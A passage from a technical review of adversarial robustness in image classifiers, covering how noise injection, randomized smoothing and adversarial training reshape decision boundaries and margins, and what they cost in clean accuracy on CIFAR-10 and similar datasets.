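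Noise injection's penalty on squared slopes suppresses high-frequency waves most, because a wave's slope grows with its frequency. Among networks trained to reproduce sums of sine waves, those trained with noise learned lower frequencies than the others.

A score made up only of low frequencies cannot have a very intricate boundary. Along a line, if the score repeats and its fastest wave completes n cycles per repeat, it crosses zero at most 2n times per repeat. Noise weakens the fast waves but does not remove them, so they can still add crossings where the score is close to zero.

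The main term is an approximation, and it has been checked mostly at the start of training. It was larger than the remaining terms in 250 freshly initialized networks and during the first 100 training steps of ten others. Camuto and colleagues also trained networks on SVHN with the penalty instead of noise, and the test loss changed in a similar way to the loss with noise.

### Blurring the class regions

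A noisy input z could have come from many clean inputs. Under squared loss, the network's best output is the average label of those inputs, weighted by how likely the noise was to turn each one into z. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) expresses this as a convolution, which is a moving weighted average. If the data cover the whole input space evenly, the network learns the clean labels blurred by the noise distribution. The most accurate classifier on noisy inputs then outputs +1 wherever class +1 makes up more than half of the blurred mixture.

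In the island example from the previous section, class +1 occupies the stretch from 4 to 4.6 on a line, with class −1 on both sides. The next +1 region is far enough away to ignore, so the share of class +1 at the island's center after blurring is 2Φ(0.3/σ) − 1, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function.

| Noise level σ | Share of class +1 at the center | Width of the island that remains |
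|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | none |

The island hardly changes until the noise level σ is about half the island's width, then shrinks quickly and vanishes once σ exceeds 0.445, or 74% of the width. Under attack, a budget of 0.15, a quarter of the width, was enough to make dropping the island worthwhile. The best classifier under noise is also unique, because the blurred share is a smooth curve that equals one half only at isolated points. It therefore cannot keep arbitrary fragments of the island, as an adversarial Bayes classifier can.

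When the data are not spread evenly, the best classifier under noise compares the blurred densities of the two classes, and one class's region can grow. In the earlier example of two classes centered at 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 2, noise with σ = 0.5 widens the narrower class's region slightly, from ±1.36 to ±1.47, because it spreads points from that dense class into the surrounding area. An attack with a budget of 0.5 widened the region to ±2.35.

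On a finite training set, the blurred densities are sums of Gaussian bumps, one per training example. If the noise is very weak, the ideal classifier gives each point the label of its nearest example, so its boundary can be as jagged as the data. The boundary becomes smooth only when the noise level σ is comparable to the distance between examples. If the examples are evenly spaced on a line and one is mislabeled, a region around it keeps the wrong label until σ reaches 80% of the spacing.

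This fits the experiments of Piwek and colleagues, where noise injection simplified the boundary on the spirals but hardly changed it on the clusters. On the spirals, the noise level was roughly the size of the margin, so many noisy points landed near the boundary. On the clusters, the noise raised each cluster's standard deviation only from 0.10 to 0.14, while the midpoint between neighboring centers is 0.5 from each center. Only about one noisy point in 5,000 gets that far in a given direction, so the noise had almost no influence on the boundary there.

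Reed and colleagues also found an exact formula for blurring networks with one hidden layer, a linear output, and hidden units that apply Φ to a weighted sum of the inputs. Averaging such a network's output over Gaussian noise gives the same network with each hidden unit's weight vector w divided by √(1 + σ²‖w‖²). With σ = 0.1, a weight vector of length 1 shrinks to 0.995, one of length 10 to 7.1, and one of length 100 to 9.95. The new length is always below 1/σ, so averaging barely changes gentle units but flattens steep ones.

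### Curvature decides how far the boundary moves

Suppose class +1 fills a ball of radius r in d dimensions, the data are spread evenly, and every label is correct. Noise moves a point near the surface in two ways. The component along the radius pushes it inwards or outwards with equal probability. The other d − 1 components push it sideways, and on a round surface every sideways step leads outwards. By Pythagoras, a sideways step of length t takes a point from distance s to √(s² + t²) from the center, or about s + t²/(2s). Since t² averages σ²(d − 1), a typical noisy copy ends up farther out by

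$$\frac{\sigma^2(d-1)}{2r}$$

The boundary therefore moves inwards from the true border by this distance, to the points where the two classes are tied. The formula holds when the shift is small compared with r. For borders of other shapes, the sum of the principal curvatures replaces (d − 1)/r. On a flat border, the classes are tied at the border at any noise level, so the boundary does not move.

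Blurring a region and keeping the points where the blurred value is above one half is one step of the Merriman–Bence–Osher scheme, a method for computing mean curvature flow. One step with noise level σ corresponds to running the flow for time σ²/2. Noise injection takes only one such step, because every pass through the training data blurs the same original labels.

Noise moves the boundary much farther at corners than along smooth stretches. If class +1 fills a quarter of the plane, the blurred boundary passes the corner at a distance of 0.77σ, whereas smooth stretches move by an amount proportional to σ². Weak noise therefore removes the sharpest features first.

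In two dimensions, noise moves a smooth boundary far less than an attack of the same size. For the disc of radius 1, an attack with ε = 0.1 moves the boundary inwards by 0.1, while noise with σ = 0.1 moves it by 0.005. Halving both gives shifts of 0.05 and 0.00125, because the attack's effect is proportional to ε and the noise's to σ². The attacker can already flip every point in the strip along the border, so assigning that strip to the other class adds no error under attack. Noise flips a point just inside the border slightly less than half the time, so assigning that point to the other class raises the error under noise, unless the border's curvature pushes that fraction above half.

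In many dimensions, noise can instead move the boundary more than an attack does. For a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 moves the boundary inwards by about 1.7, while an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.1 moves it by 0.1. The noise has thousands of sideways components, and each pushes the input slightly outward. The noise is also much larger than the attack, with a typical length of 5.5.

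Unlike a ball, a decision boundary around photographs can have curvatures of opposite sign, which can cancel. If the boundary has curvature 0.1 in 100 directions and is flat in the rest, noise with σ = 0.25 moves it by about 0.3. If half of those curvatures have the opposite sign, the predicted shift is zero, even though the boundary bends just as much. So the averaging argument doesn't guarantee that noise injection flattens a saddle-shaped boundary, and the theory of adversarial training has the same gap.

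### Why random noise rarely finds the nearest boundary point

If the boundary is flat, the worst-case perturbation of an image points straight at the boundary, and its length is the image's margin m. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along that line, so a random perturbation must be about m√d long to reach the boundary, or about √d times as long as the worst-case one.

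By the same reasoning, an attacker restricted to a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times the margin m. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the input dimensions. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the input dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the margin.

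For curved boundaries, their theorem requires the product of margin and curvature to be less than about 0.2k/d. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the product must be below 0.00007, so the theorem covers only extremely flat boundaries. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their measurements suggest that real networks behave as if they met it, at least in the subspaces tested.

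Flatness also explains why weak noise is a poor defence. Noise crosses a flat boundary at distance m with probability Φ(−m/σ). With σ = 0.1, it crosses a boundary at distance 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, about 3 times in 10 million. Training for 200 epochs uses 200 noisy copies of each image, so for nearly all images no copy would cross a boundary at that distance. With σ = 0.5, 16% of the copies would cross and raise the training loss.

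*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that networks trained with noise still made many errors on copies of most CIFAR test images with Gaussian noise added. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, a flat boundary would be only 2.3σ from that image, which is 0.23 for σ = 0.1.

### Noise at prediction time

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a majority vote of the trained network's predictions on noisy copies of it. This vote blurs the network's class regions, so the results on balls and corners apply directly.

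Its guarantee comes from asking how bad the network's regions could be. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the network gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker moves x by δ. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers with this share at x, the one whose vote falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, x is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and the share after the move is

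$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This probability stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), the guaranteed radius from the first section. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. Knowing p alone, we can't guarantee a larger radius, because with a flat boundary the smoothed classifier's prediction can change at exactly this distance.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if every copy gets the same label, this estimate can guarantee a radius of only about 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence. A large guaranteed radius therefore requires a large σ, which blurs more.

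*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2020) proves that this blurring shrinks any bounded class region once σ is large enough. A ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50. For a ball of radius r in d dimensions, when d is large, the threshold is close to r/√d, the noise level at which a typical perturbation is as long as the radius. The tip of a cone retreats in proportion to σ, like the corner in the plane, but the cone never disappears.

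They infer that a class region vanishes by σ = 0.708 in any dimension if it lies within the ball that encloses all valid images. It is doubtful that real networks meet this condition, because their class regions can extend far beyond the range of valid images, and training on noisy inputs gives a network examples from outside that range.

The effect on real classes is still large. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, and at σ = 0.25 at least three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of 0%. Some of this drop in accuracy may come from the networks never having seen noisy images, not from geometry. But a gap between classes remains after training with noise. At σ = 1, the smoothed network recognized 68% of ships and 22% of cats.

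Training with noise can expand the region of a compact class, as in the example with the two standard deviations, and smoothing at prediction time then shrinks it. Mohapatra and colleagues show that the two effects do not cancel in general, and that with strong noise a compact class can cover most of the input space. Averaging the training loss over 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image, instead of one, slightly narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes. With 50 copies and σ = 0.5, accuracy on the worst class fell from 52% to 0%. Mohapatra and colleagues take this as a sign that the training objective is at fault, although such a sudden drop could also mean that training failed.

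## Does a wider margin make the boundary simpler or more complex?

Adversarial training and noise injection both push the decision boundary away from the training points. This leaves it less room to wiggle, which could explain why both methods simplify it. But keeping a distance from every point can also force the boundary to bend where a straight one would have separated the classes. Whether the boundary counts as simpler depends mostly on what it is compared with. In most experiments, robust boundaries are simpler than those from ordinary training, but they can be more complex than the simplest boundary that classifies the data correctly.

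### Less room to wiggle

Suppose the two classes fill the regions above and below an empty corridor of width 2. Any boundary inside the corridor classifies everything correctly, including a zigzag that runs from wall to wall. If every point must have a margin of at least m, the boundary has to stay within 1 − m of the corridor's midline. A zigzag that repeats once per unit of length and uses all the available room is then √(1 + 16(1 − m)²) times as long as a straight boundary. This ratio is 3.7 for a margin of 0.1, 2.2 for 0.5 and 1.08 for 0.9, and at a margin of 1 the boundary must be straight.

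The zigzag has two flat pieces per unit of length at every margin below 1, no matter how shallow it gets. A wide margin therefore limits how long the boundary is and how sharply it bends, but not how many pieces it has. Something else, such as weight decay, has to remove the pieces no longer needed to fit the data.

Noise injection also favors a wide margin, but only up to two or three times the noise level σ, because noise rarely pushes a point across a flat boundary farther away than that.

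### How adversarial training changes margins

Adversarial training doesn't always widen the margin, as Ding, Sharma and colleagues showed in *MMA Training* (2018). They use a loss equal to the strongest rival's logit minus the true class's logit, which is negative for a correct answer and zero on the boundary. Each training step lowers the largest value of this loss within the budget ε. The effect on an example depends on its current margin:

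- If ε equals the margin, the worst point within the budget lies on the boundary. Lowering the loss there pushes the boundary away.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, the step pushes away a level set of the loss that lies between the example and the boundary. The distance to that level set is a lower bound on the margin, so the bound rises.
- If ε is larger than the margin, the step pushes away a level set on the far side of the boundary. The distance to it is only an upper bound on the margin, and the margin itself can shrink.

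For example, suppose the loss at distance t from an example is t − 1, so the example's margin is 1, and the budget is 2. A training step that changes the loss to (t − 0.5)/3 lowers the worst loss within the budget from 1 to 0.5, but it also cuts the margin from 1 to 0.5. With the cross-entropy loss, the lower-bound result holds approximately, for budgets up to a slightly smaller "soft" margin.

Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images through PGD training with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, five times the usual one. The average margin grew, and some margins exceeded 2.5, but 37.8% of the images still had a margin below 0.05 at the end. This group includes misclassified images, whose margin they define as zero.

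Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, has no fixed perturbation budget. For each correctly classified example, it approximates the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary and trains on the perturbed example, unless the margin already exceeds a cap. It trains on misclassified examples without perturbing them. With a cap of 3, only 20.4% of the tracked images ended up with a margin below 0.05.

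Under ℓ∞ attacks, MMA training and PGD training gave similar results at the usual budget of 8/255. MMA training with a cap of 32/255 reached 84.4% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy under attack, against 85.1% and 46.5% for PGD training with a budget of 8/255. Under attacks at 16/255, MMA training reached 18.9% accuracy and PGD training 12.3%. PGD training with a budget of 24/255 fell to 10.9% clean accuracy, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give. Raising that budget gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs brought clean accuracy up to 58.4%, as the theory would suggest, because the budget then starts below most margins.

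Ordinary training tends to narrow margins. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the margins of 1,000 images after every epoch with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the average margin jumped in the first epoch and then declined, even while test error was still falling. Training and test images had about the same margins. When PGD examples replaced half of each training batch, the average margin stayed much higher. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 margin was nearly twice that of ordinary training, although the training used an ℓ∞ attack.

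These estimates are upper bounds, since DeepFool can miss a closer boundary point, and the comparison with adversarial training covers only simple image sets. Still, the same architecture can learn either narrow or wide margins on those sets, so a lack of capacity can't explain the narrowing there.

An estimate of the margin may not constrain the boundary. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton) compared several losses that aim to widen margins, for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The simplest, from Elsayed and colleagues, estimates the margin by dividing the gap between two logits by the size of the gap's gradient. A network can raise this estimate without moving its boundary. If the gap is 1 at an image and shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per unit of distance, the estimated margin is 10, even if the gap suddenly drops to zero at a distance of 0.2.

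The best version of this loss kept 49.3% accuracy under an improved PGD attack but only 0.13% under AutoAttack. DyART, a more elaborate method that searches for the actual nearest boundary point and computes how the margin changes with the weights, kept 33.2% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 89.2% for ordinary training. Brooks and colleagues attribute DyART's advantage to its more accurate margin gradient, because replacing only the margin estimate with a more precise search didn't help.

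These three studies show that training can widen margins, but none of them measured whether the boundary became simpler as a result.

### Boundary thickness

A boundary can also be "thick", meaning that the network's confidence changes gradually across it. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure this along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example. They record the length over which the difference between the two classes' probabilities lies between two fixed values, usually 0 and 0.75. The average over many images is the boundary thickness. If the two values are 0 and 1 and the line ends at the nearest boundary point, the length equals the image's margin.

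For a linear classifier with two classes, the thickness between 0 and 0.75 is 1.95 divided by the length of the weight vector. The classifier with weights (3, 4) from the first section therefore has a thickness of 0.39. Multiplying all its scores by ten reduces the thickness to 0.039 but does not move the boundary. So thickness depends on the function around the boundary as well as on the boundary itself, and a very wavy boundary can be thick.

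Yang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the learning rate, two weight penalties, the length of training and a form of data augmentation. Changing any of the five could thicken the boundary, and networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy and a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Ranking the networks by thickness matched their ranking by robustness, but ranking them by average margin, estimated along an attack direction, did not. So a network's robustness on new images depends on more than its average margin.

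Noise can thicken the boundary as well. In mixup, a network trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. Yang and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two images with pure noise and gave the noise its own class. The boundary became thicker than with plain mixup, and accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 rose from 2.0% to 11.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.4%.

### When a wide margin requires bends

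In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues construct data that a straight line can separate, but only with a narrow margin. In the example below, each sign marks the center of a disc of radius 0.3 and shows the class of every point in that disc.

| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 | x₁ = 3 | x₁ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 3 | | | + | − |
| x₂ = 2 | | + | − | |
| x₂ = 1 | + | − | | |

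The diagonal line x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 separates the two classes. Every center is 0.354 from it, so the nearest data points have a margin of 0.054, the largest any straight line can achieve. A staircase of vertical and horizontal segments halfway between neighboring discs passes 0.5 from every center, which gives a margin of 0.2.

An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can flip the line's classification of 3.6% of the data, and a budget of 0.15 raises this to about 10%. Neither budget is enough to flip any of the staircase's classifications. The staircase needs five flat pieces for these six discs, and more with every disc added, while the line needs only one.

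This example doesn't contradict the perimeter result of Bungert and colleagues, because their nonlocal perimeter counts only data near the boundary. At a budget of 0.1, this perimeter is 0.36 for the line and zero for the staircase, although the staircase is about √2 times as long.

The simplest suitable boundary changes with the budget.

| Budget | Simplest boundary with the lowest possible error under attack |
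|---|---|
| Up to 0.054 | A straight line |
| 0.054 to 0.2 | A boundary that bends around the discs |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Depends on which errors the classifier accepts, since some are unavoidable |
| 0.5 and above | None: the same label everywhere is at least as good as anything else |

The last row follows from pairing each point of class +1 with the point of class −1 one unit to its right. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move both points to the same place, where the classifier gets one of them wrong. As the budget grows, the boundary therefore becomes more complex and then disappears.

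Sanyal and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on data of this kind. Ordinary training produced the simplest boundary, and adversarial training produced the most complex one, with the widest margin. Training with a separate label for every disc and merging the labels afterwards produced a boundary in between. The researchers judged complexity from plots and did not count pieces. They also point out that the staircase is not more complex in the statistical sense. The VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, is one lower for their staircase-like classifiers than for straight lines.

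In another experiment, adversarial training simplified the boundary. The data filled discs of very different sizes. Ordinary training produced a boundary that classified every disc correctly but passed very close to many of them. The boundary from adversarial training left out the smallest discs and kept a wide margin around the rest, as the theory of narrow islands predicts.

Adversarial training also kept a network from fitting some wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the MNIST training images random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labelled images would have received a wrong label, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels, and its boundary must have bent around them.

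### Tasks that only complex classifiers can solve robustly

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives examples in which a simple classifier is accurate and withstands random noise, but only a more complex one withstands adversarial perturbations.

In one example, each coordinate of the input matches the label (+1 or −1) with probability 51% and has the opposite sign otherwise. A linear classifier adds up the coordinates and predicts the sign of the sum. With 40,000 coordinates, the sum averages 800 in the direction of the correct label with a standard deviation of about 200, so the classifier is almost always right. Random noise of up to ±0.5 on each coordinate mostly cancels out. An attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.5 in the wrong direction shifts the sum by 20,000.

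No linear classifier solves this problem. A classifier that uses a single coordinate withstands the attack but is right only 51% of the time. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before summing defeats the attack, because a change of 0.5 can't alter the rounded value.

The rounding classifier's boundary is far more intricate than the linear classifier's. The rounding classifier changes its answer when one coordinate changes sign while the others are evenly split. With 21 coordinates, its boundary has about 3.9 million flat pieces, compared with one for the linear classifier. Yet the rounding classifier is not a complicated program, which Nakkiran acknowledges as a weakness of the example.

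Nakkiran's other example avoids this weakness. The label is a function of a long string of bits, and no fast algorithm can compute that function better than guessing. One extra coordinate also encodes the label, with a small signal of size ε. An ordinary classifier reads that coordinate and is always right. An attacker with budget ε can erase the signal, so a robust classifier has to compute the hard function. Constructions like these prove that robustness can require complexity, but not that it does for photographs. As indirect support, Nakkiran notes that Mądry and colleagues found larger networks to be more robust, up to a point, but a larger network doesn't have to learn a more complex boundary.

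*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) offers similar evidence from image classifiers. When the researchers adjusted networks to favor more complex functions, accuracy under most gradient-based attacks, including PGD, tended to improve. Under an attack that uses only the network's output scores, favoring simpler functions could still help. This may be because the more complex networks had less useful gradients, which would weaken the gradient-based attacks without making the networks more robust. The experiment also concerns the complexity of the whole function rather than of its boundary.

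### Variability is not bending

Lei and colleagues call a boundary complex when it depends on many examples. They argue that adversarial training turns each data point into a ball, which lets more examples influence the boundary.

This argument fails in a simple case. If a straight line separates two classes and each point grows into an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, the widest-margin line doesn't move, as long as the two classes' balls stay on opposite sides of it. The same points still determine its position.

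The experiments measured how often networks trained with different random seeds disagree, not how many examples an adversarially trained boundary depends on. They used 100,000 synthetic images for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three architectures and ten runs per setting. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 raised the disagreement considerably and lowered test accuracy. Disagreement can rise simply because the networks make more mistakes, whatever the shape of their boundaries.

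### A threshold for photographs

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, try to calculate the perturbation budget at which robustness requires extra bends in the decision boundary for real datasets.

1. For each training image, find its d nearest neighbors in another class, where d is the number of input coordinates. A flat boundary can separate the image from these d neighbors, barring special arrangements such as all the points lying in one plane.
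2. Find the closest mixture, which is the weighted average of the neighbors that lies nearest to the image. Call its distance r′, and call the distance to the nearest single neighbor r.
3. Repeat for every image and every other class. R* is the smallest r′ in the dataset, and R is the smallest r.

Suppose a point of class A lies at (0, 0) in the plane, and its two neighbors in class B lie at (−1, 0.3) and (1, 0.3). Each neighbor is 1.04 away, so balls of radius 0.5 around the three points don't overlap. But the closest point on the segment between the two neighbors is (0, 0.3), only 0.3 away. If an attacker can move the A point there and the classifier must still label it A, no straight line can separate the classes, because the moved point lies between the two B points. The boundary has to bulge up between them.

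R/2 is the largest budget at which balls around images of different classes can't overlap. The threshold is informative only if R* is below R/2, because otherwise the balls overlap before the threshold matters. Kienitz and colleagues computed these ℓ2 distances for four datasets. The last column gives the number of pairs of an image and another class for which the closest mixture lies within R/2 of the image.

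| Dataset | R/2 | R* | Critical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 | 132 |
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 | 2,501 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 | 0 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 | 0 |

For SVHN, they also use a value of 0.525 elsewhere without explaining the difference. The CIFAR-10 value isn't very stable either. It fell to between 0.44 and 0.50 when they resized the images and rose to 2.31 when they used two neighbors instead of 3,072.

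The threshold is lower if the neighbors must also withstand the attack. In the plane example, the best straight line runs halfway between the A point and the mixture, with a margin of 0.15, so it fails for budgets above 0.15. By the same reasoning, forced bends on CIFAR-10 can begin at half of R*, or 0.289, which is below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But at that budget the criterion applies to at most the 132 critical pairs, out of 450,000 pairs of a training image and another class. The criterion may also miss other necessary bends.

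The argument also assumes that the mixture belongs to the same class as the original image. Kienitz and colleagues found that most critical mixtures from CIFAR-10 were strongly blurred and showed no recognizable object. They therefore also interpret R* as the largest sensible budget, since beyond it adversarial training assigns labels to images that shouldn't have one. For ℓ∞ attacks, changing about 340 of an image's 1,024 pixels by 8/255 is enough to exceed 0.578 in ℓ2 length, if each pixel is counted once rather than once per color channel.

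### Robust and ordinary networks compared

To test whether real networks learn these extra bends, Kienitz and colleagues took 13 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. They retrained each architecture from scratch on the ordinary training images and checked whether each network gave the 132 critical mixtures the same label as the original images.

In all 13 pairs, the robust network kept the original label more often, on average for 83% of the mixtures compared with 54% for the ordinary network, a difference of about 38 images. The robust networks were also usually less confident about the mixtures, which is desirable for blurred pictures without an object. Kienitz and colleagues conclude that robust networks have more complex boundaries.

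Kienitz and colleagues also tested 26,608 mixtures that lie less than half as far from their original image as its nearest neighbor does. The robust networks again kept the label more often in all 13 pairs, for 55% of the mixtures on average compared with 33% for their counterparts, so the small sample isn't the main problem.

The larger problem is that the test measures complexity only indirectly. Keeping the label at a mixture requires a bend in the boundary only if the network also classifies all the neighbors correctly, which the test doesn't check. A robust network with a flat boundary that misclassifies a few neighbors would also pass. This is plausible because adversarially trained networks often misclassify some of their training images. A wide margin by itself also makes a network more likely to keep its label at a nearby point.

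### Training beyond the threshold

Kienitz and colleagues simulated training beyond R* by adding mixtures to the training data of a small convolutional network. Adding the 132 critical mixtures to CIFAR-10 made no measurable difference. They then combined these 132 with small random samples of ordinary images. As the mixtures' share of the training set rose, test accuracy fell and accuracy under FGSM attacks rose.

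Adding all 26,608 mixtures to the full training set lowered test accuracy when each mixture had the label of its original image, and raised it when each had the label of the neighbors. Mixtures with the original label raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 52.1% to 60.0%, but lowered it on out-of-focus images from 69.1% to 64.7%. On SVHN, adding just the 2,501 critical mixtures lowered test accuracy.

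These experiments show that mislabeled or ambiguous mixtures can hurt accuracy on clean images. They are weaker evidence that R* is the largest feasible budget, because Kienitz and colleagues did not compare adversarial training at budgets below and above it. Sanyal and colleagues found that an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 reduced a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 92.8%, and a budget of 1 reduced it to 81.6%. Some of the loss therefore appears at budgets well below R*.

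### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Lei and colleagues measured disagreement between training runs, and Kienitz and colleagues checked labels at selected points. Piwek and colleagues counted flat pieces, and Paiton and colleagues measured curvature, so the last two studies bear more directly on the boundary's shape. But different measures don't explain the result of Sanyal and colleagues. Their staircase has more pieces and is longer than the straight line, and adversarial training visibly favored the more complex boundary on that data.

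Whether a wider margin makes the boundary simpler or more complex depends largely on how complex the boundary from ordinary training is. On the staircase data, ordinary training finds a boundary close to the simplest accurate one, so robustness can only add bends. The spirals of Piwek and colleagues need a complex boundary, but ordinary training adds many pieces that adversarial training does without. On the discs of different sizes, adversarial training also gives a simpler boundary, because it ignores small discs that ordinary training bends the boundary around.

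CIFAR-10 looks more like the spirals than the staircase, since Paiton and colleagues found that an ordinary network's boundary there is more curved than an adversarially trained one's. Kienitz and colleagues instead assume that a flat boundary could separate each image from its neighbors. Robustness may require some bends that the simplest possible boundary wouldn't have, and ordinary training may still produce many more bends than robustness requires.

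The perturbation budget determines how many extra bends the boundary needs. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment on data with two kinds of coordinates, either of which is enough to identify the class. The two classes alternate in five bands along the simpler coordinates and in seven along the more complex ones. When the budget was no larger than the margin the simpler coordinates allow, adversarially trained networks relied only on those coordinates. Randomizing them reduced accuracy to 50%, while randomizing the complex ones had no effect. With larger budgets, a robust classifier would have needed both kinds, but adversarial training produced a classifier that was right only half the time.

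Adversarial training doesn't reliably find a more complex boundary, even when robustness requires one. When the perturbation budget is too large for the simpler solution, training can collapse instead, as PGD training did on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. Complexity is therefore less likely to grow steadily with the budget in real networks.

Overall, the evidence supports the baseline as the main explanation, with the budget determining when the exception applies. The evidence for images is thin, mainly one curvature study and one indirect test. An exact count of boundary pieces on the staircase data would settle part of the question. Networks as small as those of Piwek and colleagues should be able to learn this data, and as the budget passes 0.054, adversarial training should produce more boundary pieces than ordinary training.

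## How much clean accuracy do the methods cost?

At the usual perturbation budgets, adversarial training lowers a network's clean accuracy by about 8 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 20 on CIFAR-100, compared with ordinary training on the same images. With tens of millions of extra synthetic images, the best robust networks come much closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary ones. Noise strong enough for useful guarantees through randomized smoothing lowers clean accuracy at least as much as adversarial training does. The loss shrinks at small budgets, and on some low-dimensional data it disappears or becomes a gain.

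### The same network trained both ways

The table compares networks of the same architecture with and without adversarial training. All the adversarially trained networks used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each.

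| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Loss (points) | Robust accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.0 | 82.9 | 10.1 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 8.5 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-S | 94.5 | 83.1 | 11.4 | 40.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 96.3 | 85.0 | 11.2 | 41.2 |
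| CIFAR-10 | Swin-B | 87.3 | 72.0 | 15.3 | 35.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 80.8 | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B | 86.1 | 64.1 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B | 80.9 | 58.8 | 22.1 | 14.9 |

The ViT and Swin rows come from *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026). These networks are transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and all started from weights learned on ImageNet. Without adversarial training, their robust accuracy was 0%.

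In the other rows, the adversarial training results are averages of three runs in *Robust Alignment*, and the ordinary accuracies are published figures that *VanillaBench* collects. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 with 94.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and with this baseline the accuracy loss is 7.3 points instead of 8.5.

Adversarial training lowers ViT-B's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about ten points, which means it makes four times as many errors as the ordinary ViT-B. It makes 2.6 times as many on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 times as many on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy falls by more points on these harder datasets, but the number of errors grows by a smaller factor.

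The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the version of adversarial training. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got 86.2% clean and 41.4% robust accuracy with TRADES, about the same as with PGD training. MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples, had lower clean accuracy (75.9%) but higher robust accuracy (44.7%). In *Robust Alignment*, MART had five points less clean accuracy than PGD training for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and no higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

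Training that flattens the loss without using adversarial examples lowers clean accuracy by a similar amount. The ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained with a curvature penalty has 83.1% clean and 38.5% robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard. PGD training gives the same clean accuracy and about eight points more robust accuracy.

### The cost across published networks

*VanillaBench* extends the comparison to 186 robust networks from RobustBench. For 90 of them, it found a published clean accuracy for exactly the same architecture with ordinary training. The table shows the average, smallest and largest loss in clean accuracy for those 90, and the average gap between all 186 networks and the best ordinary classifier of any architecture.

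| Dataset and budget | Networks with an exact match | Average loss (points) | Range | Average distance from the best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
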